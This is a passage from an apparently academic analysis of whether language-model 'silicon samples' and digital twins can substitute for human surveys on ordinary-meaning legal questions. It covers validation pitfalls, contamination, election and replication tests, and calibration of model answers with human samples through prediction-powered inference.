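Program X's predictions are off by 1.4 points on average, which is 14 per cent of the scale, so its accuracy is 0.86. Its accuracy is this high because all the answers and all its predictions are in the upper half of the scale. The correlation between its predictions and the answers is only 0.19, so the predictions are a poor guide to who gave the higher answers. Program Y ranks the five people perfectly, but all its predictions are four points too low. Program Z has the highest accuracy of the three, though it predicts 7 for everyone and so doesn't distinguish between people at all.

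Peng and colleagues report results for a question about lack of control. Personas built only from demographic facts had an accuracy of 0.892 and a correlation of 0.105 with people's answers. Full twins, built with more personal data, had an accuracy of 0.907 and a correlation of 0.555. The extra data greatly improved the ranking of people but barely changed the accuracy.

The same held, less strongly, across the studies. Full twins were not significantly more accurate than demographic personas, but they correlated better with people's answers. XGBoost, a standard prediction program, would have needed training answers from about 180 participants in the same study to match the twins' correlation. The twins therefore carried some information about individuals, but only a little, since a correlation of 0.197 corresponds to about 4 per cent of the variation between people.

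These correlations are not comparable with those from the insurance survey, because Peng and colleagues correlate across people within one question. GPT-4's $R^2$ of 0.60 in the insurance survey corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77 across claims. Park and colleagues (2024), who built twins of over 1,000 people from interview transcripts, reported higher correlations, but they computed them across questions for each person. High correlations are easier to get that way, since some questions get high answers from nearly everyone. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, those twins matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as people matched their own.

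A court usually needs to know what share of people would give an answer, not what any particular person would say. Suppose 55 of 100 people say a trampoline is landscaping, and a silicon sample also has 55 yes answers but assigns them to the wrong people. The correlation across people could be zero, and the court would still get the right share. So the low individual correlation is a serious problem for someone who wants a twin to shop or negotiate for its owner, but a much smaller problem for the proxy claim.

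The proxy claim depends on how well twins reproduce the average and spread of human answers, and those results were not good either. Averaged over the outcomes, the twins' mean answer differed from the human mean by 0.352 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question that divided people evenly, that would be an error of about 18 percentage points. Peng and colleagues compare it to the error expected from surveying only about ten people, so Roberts's poll of 100 speakers would have been considerably more accurate.

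Detailed personal data did not improve the estimates of the average. It widened the spread of the twins' answers, but they still varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins did better on social and personality questions than on political ones. They were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views, which fits Ratto's finding about disadvantaged groups.

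### Samples that agree with themselves

A silicon sample, like a single chatbot, can be reliable without being valid. Steffen Jahn and three colleagues measured reliability and validity with a 123-variable survey on plant-based meat alternatives, repeated in three weekly waves. They generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini and recruited three human samples on Prolific, according to *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a German research centre's summary of their discussion paper.

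| How the respondents were generated | Average consistency between waves |
|---|---|
| Many respondents from a single prompt | 0.59 |
| Respondents added step by step | 0.75 |
| A varied set of personas first, then a larger sample built from them | 0.86 |
| Human samples | 0.87 |

The best procedure made the synthetic samples almost as consistent as the human ones. But their average alignment with people's answers stayed below 0.50 under nearly every condition, and the better procedures improved alignment much less than consistency. Demographics and broad preferences were easier to reproduce from wave to wave than product perceptions or the relationships between answers.

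A company that checked its synthetic respondents only by running the survey again would have concluded that the third procedure worked about as well as interviewing people.

### Fourteen Senate races

Election results let pollsters check their estimates without relying on another survey. Verasight applied its synthetic method to 14 competitive US Senate races in November 2026. The firm sells surveys of people, so it had a commercial interest in the test's outcome. But it froze its forecasts five weeks before the election, so the results could not have influenced the firm's choices or the model's answers.

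For each state, Verasight drew 1,000 personas from a detailed breakdown of the population that it had adjusted to fit the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. It then asked GPT-6-sol, one of OpenAI's most advanced models at the time, for the probability that each persona would vote for each side. The table compares the forecasts with polling averages from the same date. The error is the square root of the average squared miss in the margin between the two parties. The third row can be calculated from the first two, because the squared error equals the squared lean plus the variance of the misses.

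| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Error left after removing the lean | about 6.0 points | about 5.1 points |
| Winners called, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

Verasight concludes that the synthetic samples did not match real polls. That was true in these races, but the difference was modest, and the two methods differed by only one in the number of winners they called correctly. About two thirds of the difference in squared error comes from the synthetic samples' larger lean. Because all 14 races in one election shared that lean, it is closer to one observation than to fourteen. Fitting the personas to 2024, when Trump won, may have contributed to the lean.

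GPT-6-sol came close to the polls, but it's unclear how much the model added because it wasn't compared with a simpler forecast. Much of the information was already in the population figures, and shifting each state's 2024 result by the national change in party identification might have done about as well.

The synthetic voters also got the direction of demographic divides mostly right. Their subgroup estimates had a correlation of 0.79 with those of the CNN Voter Poll, but they understated the differences between groups, while Pew's twins had overstated them. The two tests used different questions and methods, and Verasight averaged probabilities, which avoids the all-or-nothing answers in the earlier example. Because the direction of the error changes from study to study, researchers can't correct for it by shrinking every estimated gap by the same factor. The errors were largest for young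 voters, people who had not voted in 2024, and independents, a group on which GPT-3 had also failed.

### Is a poll a measurement or a forecast?

In *Frontiers in Making up People*, notes from a graduate seminar on forecasting, Recht (2026) asks whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast. A measurement has to be tied to something that exists and can be quantified, while a forecast predicts a quantity that nobody has observed yet, such as the number of ballots for a candidate. Forecasters don't have to survey voters. Some experts predict elections from economic growth and presidential approval instead.

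If a scandal changes public opinion overnight, a poll taken the next day will detect the change, with some error, because the people it reaches have changed their minds. A language model's answers will not reflect the change unless the model is given information about the scandal, and even then they would be estimates of how people usually react. Those estimates could predict the new poll accurately, but they would not depend on what the people polled now think.

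The Senate test is evidence about forecasting, and its results can be compared with an actual vote count. Pew's test is harder to interpret because its benchmark is another set of answers. Recht liked the study but asks which of the two samples is right, and whether we should trust the online survey panel. Survey panels do have errors, but those errors are a less plausible explanation for the results of Peng and colleagues, who compared each twin's answers with those of the person it represented. If the participants were unlike the general public, their twins were supposed to be unlike it in the same way.

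Recht is baffled by the enthusiasm for silicon samples but says language models are excellent at prediction. He cites new work by Eva Vivalt, who found that models predicted the outcomes of randomized trials published in 2026 with surprising accuracy. Simulated experiments of this kind are the most favourable evidence researchers have produced, and in them the model forecasts a result rather than standing in for each participant.

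Using a model's answers as a proxy for a group's answers is closer to forecasting than to measurement, because a good forecast is evidence of how the group would answer even if the model resembles no one in it. A judge who relied on such a forecast would still have to describe it accurately. A chatbot's answer does not increase the number of speakers surveyed, and it deserves weight only to the extent that the model has predicted survey results on similar questions.

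### From opinions to clauses

Interpretive questions can suit a model better than opinion polls do. The ordinary meaning of "landscaping" changes more slowly than opinions about a president, which can move within weeks, so an old training cut-off matters less. Party and race also divide Americans more on politics than they are likely to on whether a policy covers a leaking bathtub. Judges, law students and laypeople gave Tobia similar answers about vehicles. If most groups read a clause alike, a model's errors about how groups differ will do little harm, and building a thousand personas will add little. A researcher might do as well by asking once for the percentage of people who would say yes. This would not hold for every legal question, since politics probably does affect views on the reasonable length of immigration detention.

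Too little variation in the models' answers is more likely to carry over to disputes over a clause, where it would tend to make the wording look clearer than it is. The same problem appeared in Bisbee and colleagues' personas, in the digital twins, and in most of the answers about reasonableness.

Interpretive questions are also harder for a model because they are less familiar. Newspapers print polls on presidential approval every week, so a model has plenty to learn from, but hardly anyone has polled the public on the meaning of "internal source" in a water-damage clause. In Verasight's experiment with three questions, including a new one about housing and zoning, the results quickly became unreliable beyond the overall figures for Trump's approval and the party vote.

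Moral scenarios resemble legal disputes more closely than polls do because, like disputes, they call for a judgment about described facts. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 scenarios from earlier research and collected new ratings from people and models. The human and model ratings became significantly less similar, by an amount that depended on the model. Schröder and colleagues advise researchers to check the similarity for their own experiment instead of relying on an earlier check. A lawsuit nearly always involves facts that no earlier survey described, and small details often decide it.

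## What validation must show, and how human answers correct model answers

Researchers usually check a model on some questions and then trust it on others, a procedure Hullman and colleagues call "validate-then-simulate". Some test whether the model's answers shift in the same direction as people's when the facts change. Others ask readers to tell model-written answers from human ones, or compare the answers with economic theory. Brand, Israeli and Ngwe, for example, found that a GPT model's choices responded realistically to price changes, and took this as support for using such models to study what consumers want.

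Some of these checks do little to test the proxy claim. For example, if readers can't tell a model's answer from a person's, somebody might have given that answer, but we still don't know how many people would.

### Simulated experiments

The strongest evidence for trusting a model on new questions comes from simulated experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects and about 105,000 participants. They prompted GPT-4 to answer as a varied sample of Americans under each condition, and used the difference in answers between conditions as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.85 and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

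In a later version of the study, published in *Nature*, the correlation stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training cut-off, so recall of published results can't explain it. But the predicted effects were systematically too large, and the correlation was lower in a second collection of 15 very large studies. The economist Steve Bickley, commenting on this version, warns that a system that predicts human responses is not a direct substitute for people.

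A correlation of 0.85 also allows sizeable errors on individual effects. Suppose the effects in such experiments have a standard deviation of 4 points on a 100-point scale. Even after the best linear correction, the typical error is $4\sqrt{1-0.85^2}$, or about 2.1 points. If the model predicts an effect of 1 point, the true effect could easily be zero or negative.

In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 published experiments from psychology and management with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. Depending on the model, the repeated experiments reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of the main effects and 46 to 63 per cent of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. But where the original study had found no significant effect in people, the models produced a significant one 68 to 83 per cent of the time.

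A significant effect in these models is therefore almost no evidence of a significant effect in people. In the most favourable pair of figures, the model's result was significant for 81 per cent of the effects that were significant in people and 68 per cent of those that were not. If the probability of a significant human effect was 50 per cent beforehand, a significant model result raises it only to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.68), or about 54 per cent.

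The models' effects were also two to three times as large as the human ones, and both problems may have the same cause. In Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, Li explains that people's minds wander, while a model stays essentially the same from one call to the next, so its answers vary less within each group. Suppose a change in the scenario moves the average answer by 2 points for both people and a model, but the standard deviation of answers is 10 points for people and 4 for the model. Researchers usually measure effects in standard deviations, so they would report an effect of 0.2 for people and 0.5 for the model. With 100 answers per condition, only the model's effect is statistically significant.

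On this account, some of the human studies that found no effect were too small to detect a real one, and the fact that the models' answers showed it counts somewhat in their favor. But a user can't tell these effects from false positives without running a larger human study. The explanation also depends on the models' answers varying too little, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know how much people disagree.

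The high replication rates have two other limits. The models sometimes misunderstood the materials or gave identical answers on every run, so the researchers added explanations and constraints. That was reasonable, but the success rates were measured on the revised materials, and a judge who types a question into a chatbot has nobody to revise it. Replication was also much worse on socially sensitive topics. Hullman and colleagues report that the rate fell from 77 to 42 per cent for studies involving matters such as race and gender.

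Averages like these can hide complete failures. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, found nearly 100 per cent accuracy on 71 per cent of the conclusions they tested and close to zero on 18 per cent. The overall accuracy must then lie somewhere between 71 and 82 per cent, and that figure alone would not distinguish this model from one that is fairly reliable on every conclusion. Running the model again would not have shown which conclusions it got wrong.

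### Why past agreement does not bound the next error

A test on some questions can put an upper limit on a model's error rate for others only if the tester drew the test questions at random from the whole set of interest. Suppose a model matches the majority answer on all 100 questions in a random test. If it were wrong on more than 3 per cent of the whole set, it would match all 100 less than 5 per cent of the time, so the tester can be fairly confident that its error rate is below 3 per cent. But if the 100 questions came from psychology journals, the result would put no upper limit on how often the model is wrong about insurance clauses. Even a properly established error rate describes the whole set of questions, so it can't show whether the model is wrong on the one before the court.

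Moral judgment is a good example because the initial agreement was so high. Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's across 464 scenarios. Schröder and colleagues reworded scenarios from this set, often changing the meaning completely. The table gives average ratings before and after the rewording, with negative numbers for immoral acts.

| Original scenario and change | People | GPT-4o mini |
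|---|---|---|
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour; "neighbor" becomes "mosquito" | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him; "shame" becomes "shave" | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Paying off debts before buying things for oneself; the things become food for one's children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| Breaking a wounded combatant's hand to get information; "broke" becomes "took" | −2.30 → −1.16 | −3.94 → −2.59 |

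In the first three rows the model's ratings hardly moved, while people's crossed zero. In the last row the model's rating moved slightly more than people's did. So the model did respond to some small changes of wording, but the correlation of 0.95 didn't indicate which ones it would miss. GPT-4o mini was a small model released in 2024, and the leading models of late 2026 might well take the mosquito into account. The old correlation can't show whether they do, so they would have to be tested.

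A model can pass the standard statistical check, a final test on human data set aside beforehand, and still fail in new conditions. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) studied regressions that predict human behaviour from a language model's numerical encoding of a task description. In new experimental conditions, the predictions were sometimes wildly wrong or even reversed the true relationship. The usual validation techniques missed this because randomly held-back answers come from the same conditions as the rest. To learn how a model will do on an unfamiliar kind of clause, a researcher has to hold back all the human answers about some kinds of clause.

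A small average error isn't enough either. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled 90 per cent of cases correctly. Using those labels directly in a regression gave an estimate with a bias of roughly 30 per cent, and its 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time. Errors cause this problem when they are related to a variable in the analysis, for instance if a model overstates renters' answers and understates homeowners'.

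Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, give two conditions for using model answers without correcting them. The model must not have trained on the material used to test it, and replacing human answers with model answers must leave the quantity of interest unchanged. For a survey share, the second condition means the model's errors must average exactly zero. A researcher could check this only with human answers, and would not need the model if there were enough of them.

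### The parts of a validation

Each part of a good validation guards against a particular way of being misled.

| Part | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| A named population and use | Success with one group or purpose lends false support to another |
| A prompt and linking function fixed in advance | The researcher keeps whichever combination happened to fit |
| Unseen items like the target ones | Easy or familiar items inflate the score |
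| Human answers newer than the training data | The model repeats published results |
| A noise ceiling | Sampling error in the survey looks like model error |
| Simple baselines | A trivial rule would have scored as well |
| Errors reported by group | Opposite errors cancel in the total |
| Repetition when the model changes | A result for one model gets credited to its successor |

The intended use also determines how accurate a model has to be. A judge who only wants to know which reading most people prefer can tolerate an error of 15 points on a question that splits people 80 to 20. The same error would be too large for a judge deciding whether a clause is ambiguous, because it could make a substantial minority of 20 percent look like 5 percent. The researcher should therefore state the tolerable error before seeing any results.

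Fixing the prompt matters because the choice can change the conclusion as well as the score. In applications to finance and politics, Ludwig and colleagues found that switching models or rephrasing the prompt could change the size, statistical significance and even the sign of an estimate. Manning and Horton split their human data in two, used one part to choose among prompts, and measured accuracy on the other. This avoids the risk of an inflated score, which Engel and McAdams took when they chose and judged their prompt on the same 25 objects.

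Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, is harder to rule out. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with people, of which only one, by Hewitt and colleagues, tested predictions on new scenarios. Companies that sell closed models don't disclose their training data and may keep updating it. According to Ludwig and colleagues, telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't solve the problem. A researcher can test for contamination by giving the model the first half of a published survey item and checking whether it completes the item word for word. An exact completion is strong evidence that the model has seen the item, but the lack of one is little evidence that it hasn't been exposed to the study, because a model can learn a finding without memorizing the text.

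Testing a model on material that first appeared after its release gives better protection. Ludwig and colleagues recommend this, along with using models with published weights, which nobody can quietly update. Researchers studying ordinary meaning would write new clauses and losses after the model's release and then survey people about them.

Memorization does no harm in the special case where a researcher lists every question of interest in advance, such as all the combinations of 50 clauses and 40 losses, and surveys people on a random selection of them. The model may have memorized some items, but those items are about as common in the selection as in the full list, so its average accuracy on the selection is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the list. The estimate does not extend to questions outside the list, such as a lawsuit over a loss that nobody thought to include.

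Validation needs a baseline, and it needs repeating when the model changes. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, asked two OpenAI models to forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perception. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89 and GPT-3.5's at 0.07. A validation of GPT-4 would therefore have been no use to someone using the older model, and accuracy could also fall when a provider replaces the model behind a chatbot. The combined forecasts of 119 human experts reached 0.87, so GPT-4's high correlation was not evidence of unusual insight into people, though it was about as good as a panel of experts and much cheaper.

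For interpretive questions, the obvious human baseline is a guess by someone who knows the language but has not seen the survey. On the insurance claims, intuitive labels of this kind did about as well as GPT-4.

According to Schröder and colleagues, Harding and colleagues object that researchers who have to validate a simulation with human data anyway could simply use that data. This is persuasive for a single question, but less so for a researcher with thousands of questions, who might validate the model on a few hundred chosen at random and use it for the rest. The objection also assumes that human answers can only be used to test the model, when they can also be used to correct its answers.

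### Correcting the model with a random human sample

Statistical calibration combines many model answers with a smaller number of human answers to the same question. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the general method, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) explains that survey statisticians were already using the same logic in the 1980s and 1990s, when they combined human samples with predictions from statistical models. Broska, Howes and van Loon brought the method to language models in *The Mixed Subjects Design* (2025). They treat people's answers as the gold standard and the model's as "potentially informative observations".

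Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of American homeowners would call the trampoline landscaping. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if person $i$ says yes and 0 if not, and let $f_i$ be the model's predicted probability that this person says yes, given a profile with details such as age and region. The researcher has profiles and predictions for $N$ homeowners, and actual answers from a random sample of $n$ people from the same population. The corrected estimate is the model's average over all the profiles, plus the average gap between human and model answers in the sample:

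$$\hat\theta = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i-f_i\right)$$

Over repeated random samples, the gap term averages out to the true share minus the model's average prediction. Adding it to the first term cancels the model's average prediction and leaves the true share, so the estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the model's predictions are. This holds only if the people are a random sample, the profiles come from the same population, and the model was not trained on these people's answers.

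Suppose the model's predictions average 70 per cent over 10,000 profiles. In a random sample of 200 people, 55 per cent say yes, while the model's predictions for the same people average 72 per cent. The human figure is 17 points lower, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 17, or 53 per cent. This is 2 points below the human figure because the sample happened to include slightly more people whose predicted chance of saying yes is high. The overall level of the predictions doesn't affect the estimate, which would still be 53 per cent if every prediction were 20 points lower.

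If the predictions are poor, even this small adjustment may do more harm than good, so researchers multiply it by a weight $\lambda$. With $\bar Y_n$ for the sample's average answer, and $\bar f_n$ and $\bar f_N$ for the average predictions over the sample and over all the profiles, the estimate becomes

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_n - \lambda\left(\bar f_n - \bar f_N\right)$$

A weight of 1 gives the first formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. When $N$ is very large, $\bar f_N$ is practically fixed. If $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the answers and the predictions, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them across people, the variance of the estimate is

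$$\frac1n\left(\sigma_Y^2 - 2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2\right)$$

The variance is smallest at $\lambda = \rho\,\sigma_Y/\sigma_f$, where it equals $\sigma_Y^2(1-\rho^2)/n$. The human sample alone has a variance of $\sigma_Y^2/n$, so $n$ people's answers combined with the model's give the same variance as $n/(1-\rho^2)$ people's answers alone. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, derive the same factor of $1-\rho^2$ for a finite population.

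| Correlation across people | 200 people count as, with the best weight | 200 people count as, with a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 312 | 250 |
| 0.2 | 208 | 125 |

The last column applies when predictions and answers vary equally widely. With a correlation of 0.2, about what Peng and colleagues found for their digital twins, weighting the predictions perfectly adds the equivalent of only eight people to the sample, while giving them full weight loses the equivalent of 75.

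### How much calibration has gained

Gains in real surveys have been closer to the second row than the first. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones, and the combined data were equivalent to at most 11,275 human decisions. Krsteski and colleagues used 100 human answers in each of two large social surveys and gained up to 14 per cent. By the formula above, both gains correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.35.

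Better models may raise that figure, but only up to a limit, because people's answers are partly unpredictable. Hullman and colleagues point out that the same person often answers the same question differently when asked twice.

Calibration works better when the task is to label texts. Ludwig and colleagues had models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 mini label descriptions of US congressional bills that trained coders had already sorted by policy topic. They then estimated how topics relate to facts about a bill's sponsor, such as party. Estimates based only on the models' labels were often badly biased. Correcting them with the human labels for 250 of the 5,000 bills practically eliminated the bias, and the corrected estimates were on average more precise than those from the 250 human labels alone. The models can read a bill's text, which mostly determines its topic, but the text of a clause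 only partly determines how a particular homeowner will read it.

Whether a small gain is worthwhile depends on the prices of human answers and predictions. If a human answer costs $3 and a prediction costs one cent, 10,000 predictions cost $100. At a correlation of 0.6, they replace about $340 worth of human answers, and at 0.2, about $25 worth. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work out when different versions of the correction improve the precision of an experiment, and provide software for dividing a budget between people and predictions.

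The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible samples, so any one sample can still give a misleading estimate. If the human sample consists of volunteers from a paid survey website, the corrected estimate reflects whatever is unusual about them. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) applies the method to large public surveys combined with population censuses, where the sampling is more reliable.

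### One legal question, one model answer

A judge's situation is different, because a chatbot usually gives one answer to the question, not a separate prediction for each person. Then $f_i$ is the same number $f$ for everybody. Its average over the sample is $f$, its average over the population is also $f$, and the adjustment vanishes:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_n - \lambda\,(f-f) = \bar Y_n$$

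The corrected estimate equals the human average, whatever the weight. If 55 of 100 surveyed people say the trampoline is landscaping, the estimate is 55 per cent whether ChatGPT said yes, said no, or forecast that 90 per cent of people would say yes. The model's answer adds no information to the survey, and it can't be corrected without one.

Repeating the prompt doesn't help. The answers may vary between runs, but no run corresponds to a particular respondent, so the variation is unrelated to who said yes, and the best weight for the model's answers is zero. Personas could help in principle because their answers differ by profile, but only to the extent that the profiles predict how people read the clause.

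Calibration becomes much more useful when the cases are questions instead of people. Suppose a regulator wants to know the average share of policyholders who would think they were covered, across 2,000 combinations of clause and loss. The regulator could run a model on all 2,000 and survey people about a random 100. If the model did as well as GPT-4 did on the insurance claims, with an $R^2$ of 0.60, the estimate would be about as precise as one from surveying people about $100/(1-0.6)$, or 250, combinations without the model. The estimate would be trustworthy, but only for the average of the 2,000, so a court could not use it to determine how people read any one combination.

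### Pooling across questions

For the model's answer to contribute to the estimate for a single question, one has to borrow information from other questions. The simplest way is to measure the average gap between people's answers and the model's on earlier questions and add it to the model's answer on the new one. Emmenegger and colleagues show that such borrowing produces biased estimates if the gap differs even mildly between questions. For insurance claims, the gap differs enormously, as the example of the cracked bathtub full of paint showed.

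In their own method, they use the other questions more cautiously. They learn the general shape of the relationship between model scores and human answers from those questions, then correct the result with human answers from the target question. They prove that learning a straight-line relationship this way gains nothing in large samples beyond what the best weight already achieves, because rescaling the predictions in a straight line doesn't change how strongly they correlate with people's answers. Only a curved relationship can help, and even that doesn't help a judge with one model answer, since the transformed answer is still the same number for everybody and cancels as before.

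The remaining option is to give up the guarantee for individual questions and assume that the new question is a random draw from the same population as the surveyed ones. The model's typical error on the surveyed questions then indicates how far to trust it on the new one. In the earlier noise-ceiling example, a fitted line with an $R^2$ of 0.6 left an unexplained variance of 0.038. Sampling error in the survey accounted for about 0.005 of this, so the model's own error had a variance of about 0.033. A poll of about 8 people has the same error variance on a question that divides people evenly, because the error variance of a poll of $n$ people is then $0.25/n$.

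On that assumption, a model as good as GPT-4 was on the insurance claims gives about as much information as asking eight people. That may be better than intuition alone for a judge who has no survey. If the judge could run Roberts's poll of 100 speakers, adding the model would raise the effective sample size to about 108.

Even the figure of eight may be too generous, because lawsuits are not a random sample of claims like those in the survey. A fairer estimate would measure the model's errors only on surveys of clauses that people actually dispute, preferably from a random sample of filed cases, but nobody appears to have collected such surveys.

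### Using the model before the survey

Researchers can also use a model first, to decide what to ask people, an approach Hullman and colleagues discuss as "simulate-then-validate". The researcher tries many designs on the model and runs only the most promising ones with human participants. A mistake by the model then wastes a survey or causes the researcher to overlook a good question, but it is not reported as a finding about people.

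How much time this screening saves depends on how the researcher picks hypotheses. Suppose one in ten candidates is true, and the model gives a significant result for 80 per cent of the true ones and 75 per cent of the false ones, in line with what Cui and colleagues found. About 10.6 per cent of the hypotheses that pass will be true, barely more than the 10 per cent before screening. Ranking candidates by the size of the predicted effect should work better, given the correlation Hewitt and colleagues found, though it should be least reliable for small effects. Manning, Zhu and Horton simulated four social situations, such as bargaining over a mug. The predicted direction was right for 10 of 12 relationships, and both misses were among the smaller effects.

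Some uses don't require the model to resemble people. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, built a tool that turns a published study into a program and runs it with simulated participants. Twelve social scientists tried it on studies they knew and together reviewed 98 points the tool had flagged as missing, unclear or conflicting. The scientists thought it useful for understanding protocols and trying out designs, but stressed that simulated results can't replace human evidence.

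Someone planning a survey on a disputed clause could use a model in the same way, to look for an ambiguous question, a missing "can't decide" option, or a fact in the scenario that gives the answer away. The model could also propose readings of the clause that neither party had considered, which the survey could offer to respondents. Hullman and colleagues suggest that researchers who screen designs with models should routinely publish the model's results next to the human ones. Over time this would show how far such rankings can be trusted. If researchers recorded the predictions before running the surveys, they would also build up a stock of validation items that the model could not have seen.
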